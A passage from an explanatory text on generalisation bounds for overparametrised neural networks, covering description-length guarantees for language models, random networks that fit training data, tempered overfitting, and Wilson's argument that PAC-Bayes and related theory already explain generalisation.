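A gap of 0.64 means that the model's typical probability for the correct next token could be about half as high on new text as on the training text. That is still a large difference, but much smaller than the guarantee for four-bit weights would allow, even if rounding them reduced accuracy by nothing. Qiu and colleagues also found that the number of bits per parameter falls as models grow, apart from the smallest ones, and their bound falls with it.

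Experiments by Qiu and colleagues provide further evidence against the number of parameters, p, as a measure of complexity. When they compared models of different sizes at the same loss, the description became shorter as p grew a hundredfold. It also became shorter when they averaged up to eight models of 77 million parameters each. Description length also depended on the kind of data. After one pass through 5 billion tokens, models trained on random strings had very short descriptions, and models trained on text had the longest. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the saving may come from the extra computation larger models perform when they decode a description.

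The guarantee applies to the student, an imperfect copy of the teacher. The bound holds even if nobody writes out the description. Writing it out would require finding the right candidates, which would take time exponential in the KL divergence.

### Repeated training data

Repeating the training data raises the number of tokens a model processes without adding new examples. For example, a model with one billion parameters that makes ten passes through 500 million tokens processes five tokens per parameter. But the dataset contains only half a token per parameter, so the model is overparametrised even if we count every token as an example.

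Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Each pass lengthened the description used in their bound but added no new tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the complexity terms rose faster, so the best bound came after about one pass. This matches the usual experience of repetition eventually leading to overfitting. The bound may exaggerate the effect, though, because the description can only grow. If the model forgets something it learned earlier, the bits it learned that from still count towards the description's length.

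### Random networks that fit the data

Description-length bounds require a function with a short description, but they do not explain why training should find one. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) gives a possible reason by analysing a simple training method that repeatedly draws all the weights at random until the network fits the training data perfectly.

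Suppose that some small network, the teacher, gives every input its correct label. Let q be the probability that a large network with random weights computes the same function as the teacher. On average, the method needs at most 1/q draws. It therefore chooses from a list of about 1/q functions that does not depend on the data, and the finite-class bound applies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting network has a true error below ε if the number of examples exceeds

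( ln(1/q) + 3·ln(2/δ) ) / ε.

The next step is to show that q is not too small. Let each weight take one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. The large network computes the teacher's function if some of its units have the teacher's weights and put zero weight on the outputs of the surplus units. The surplus units' incoming weights and biases can then take any value. If the teacher has t units in a layer and the large network has w units in the layer before, this fixes t·w weights and t biases. Adding these up over the layers and multiplying by ln Q gives an upper bound on ln(1/q).

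Some networks also multiply each unit's weighted sum by its own scale factor. Setting just two values to zero, the scale factor and the bias, then switches off a surplus unit. The table shows the number of examples needed for a true error below 10% at 95% confidence, with 784 input features, four-bit weights, and a teacher with two hidden layers of ten units.

| Width of both hidden layers | Weights | Examples needed | Examples needed with scale factors |
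|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.8 million | 523,000 | 331,000 |
| 2,000 | 5.6 million | 828,000 | 442,000 |

A guarantee based on counting all the functions that the narrower network can compute would require about 50 million examples. The theorem therefore gives a useful guarantee for overparametrised networks, though the number of examples it requires still grows slowly with width. Random weights are more likely to produce some functions than others, because a function that needs only a few units can result from many more settings of the weights. Like Yu and colleagues' theorem, this one does not cover random labels.

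The method is impractical because, for the narrower network without scale factors, the argument allows for about 10^22,700 draws. Buzaglo and colleagues cite small experiments in which random networks that fit the data generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent, but their theorem does not cover gradient descent and assumes that the teacher makes no mistakes.

Harel and colleagues extended the analysis to noisy labels in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*. They study networks with binary weights that fit all the training labels, including the wrong ones. They prove that the smallest such network and a typical random one have an error above the minimum but well below that of guessing. Counting bits roughly explains this result. If 10% of the labels are wrong, it takes about 0.47 bits per example to specify which ones. A function with true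 error L fits n examples with probability (1 − L)ⁿ, and there are about 2^(0.47n) functions to consider. When n is large, this rules out errors above 1 − 2^(−0.47), or about 28%, if the teacher takes few bits to describe by comparison. They needed a new bound on threshold circuits to show that a network can store the wrong labels using close to 0.47 bits per example.

### Wilson's case that the theory already exists

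Wilson argues that overparametrised networks never required a new theory of generalisation. PAC-Bayes and the description-length bound are decades old, and they allow a class of functions to be as large as we like if we give some functions more weight than others. Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias. One example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that increases with the order of each term, which fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise. Wilson also shows that Gaussian processes, a standard statistical method, reproduce the behaviour that Zhang and colleagues found when they replaced some CIFAR-10 labels with random ones.

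Zhang and colleagues proposed that any good measure of complexity should distinguish between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random ones, and description length does so. With two classes, a code can describe fewer than one in a thousand of the 2ⁿ possible labellings of n examples in less than n − 10 bits. A network that fits random labels therefore almost always needs about n bits or more, so the limit on its generalisation gap is at least 59%, while the actual gap is about 50%. A network that fits true labels may have a much shorter description.

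These bounds are closely related to VC theory, although Wilson presents them as an alternative. Both limit the gap between training and test error for many functions at once, and the description-length bound is Vapnik's structural risk minimisation with a single function in each class. Wilson accepts that structural risk minimisation expresses a soft preference, but says that people rarely use it for models flexible enough to fit noise.

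A theorem that predates Wilson's paper limits how accurate any such bound can be. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) considers estimates of true error that depend only on the function class, the training set and the trained function. If the class has VC dimension V and there are at most V/2 training examples, every such estimate is off by about 1/8 or more for at least 49% of the combinations of learning method and data source that the paper considers.

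The 1/8 comes from a data distribution like the one in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's lower bound, with V equally likely shattered points, at least half of them unseen. A method's true error is zero if it happens to guess all the unseen labels correctly, and at least about 1/4 if its guesses are no better than chance. The training set and the trained function can be identical in the two cases, so any estimate of the true error based on them is off by at least 1/8 in one case.

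A description-length bound with a fixed code is valid, but it can be close to the true error only if the data suit the code. Wilson responds that real data and neural networks both tend towards functions with short descriptions. This claim doesn't follow from the bound, and the evidence for it comes from experiments. Gastpar and colleagues recommend studying particular combinations of training methods and data sources, where such assumptions can be stated explicitly.

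Wilson acknowledges that it is unclear why larger networks should favour shorter descriptions. One suggestion is that, as networks grow, solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights take up a larger share of weight space, so training is more likely to find them. Buzaglo and colleagues prove something similar for random networks when a small teacher network labels the data, but there is no such theorem for training large language models.

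Long-standing theory therefore only partly covers these networks, because it supplies the inequality but not the descriptions that make it useful. At 16 bits per weight, the inequality gives a limit of 1,480% for Jordan's image classifier. The better results depend on codes that researchers developed in the last few years, and the guarantees apply to the compressed or distilled networks that those codes describe.
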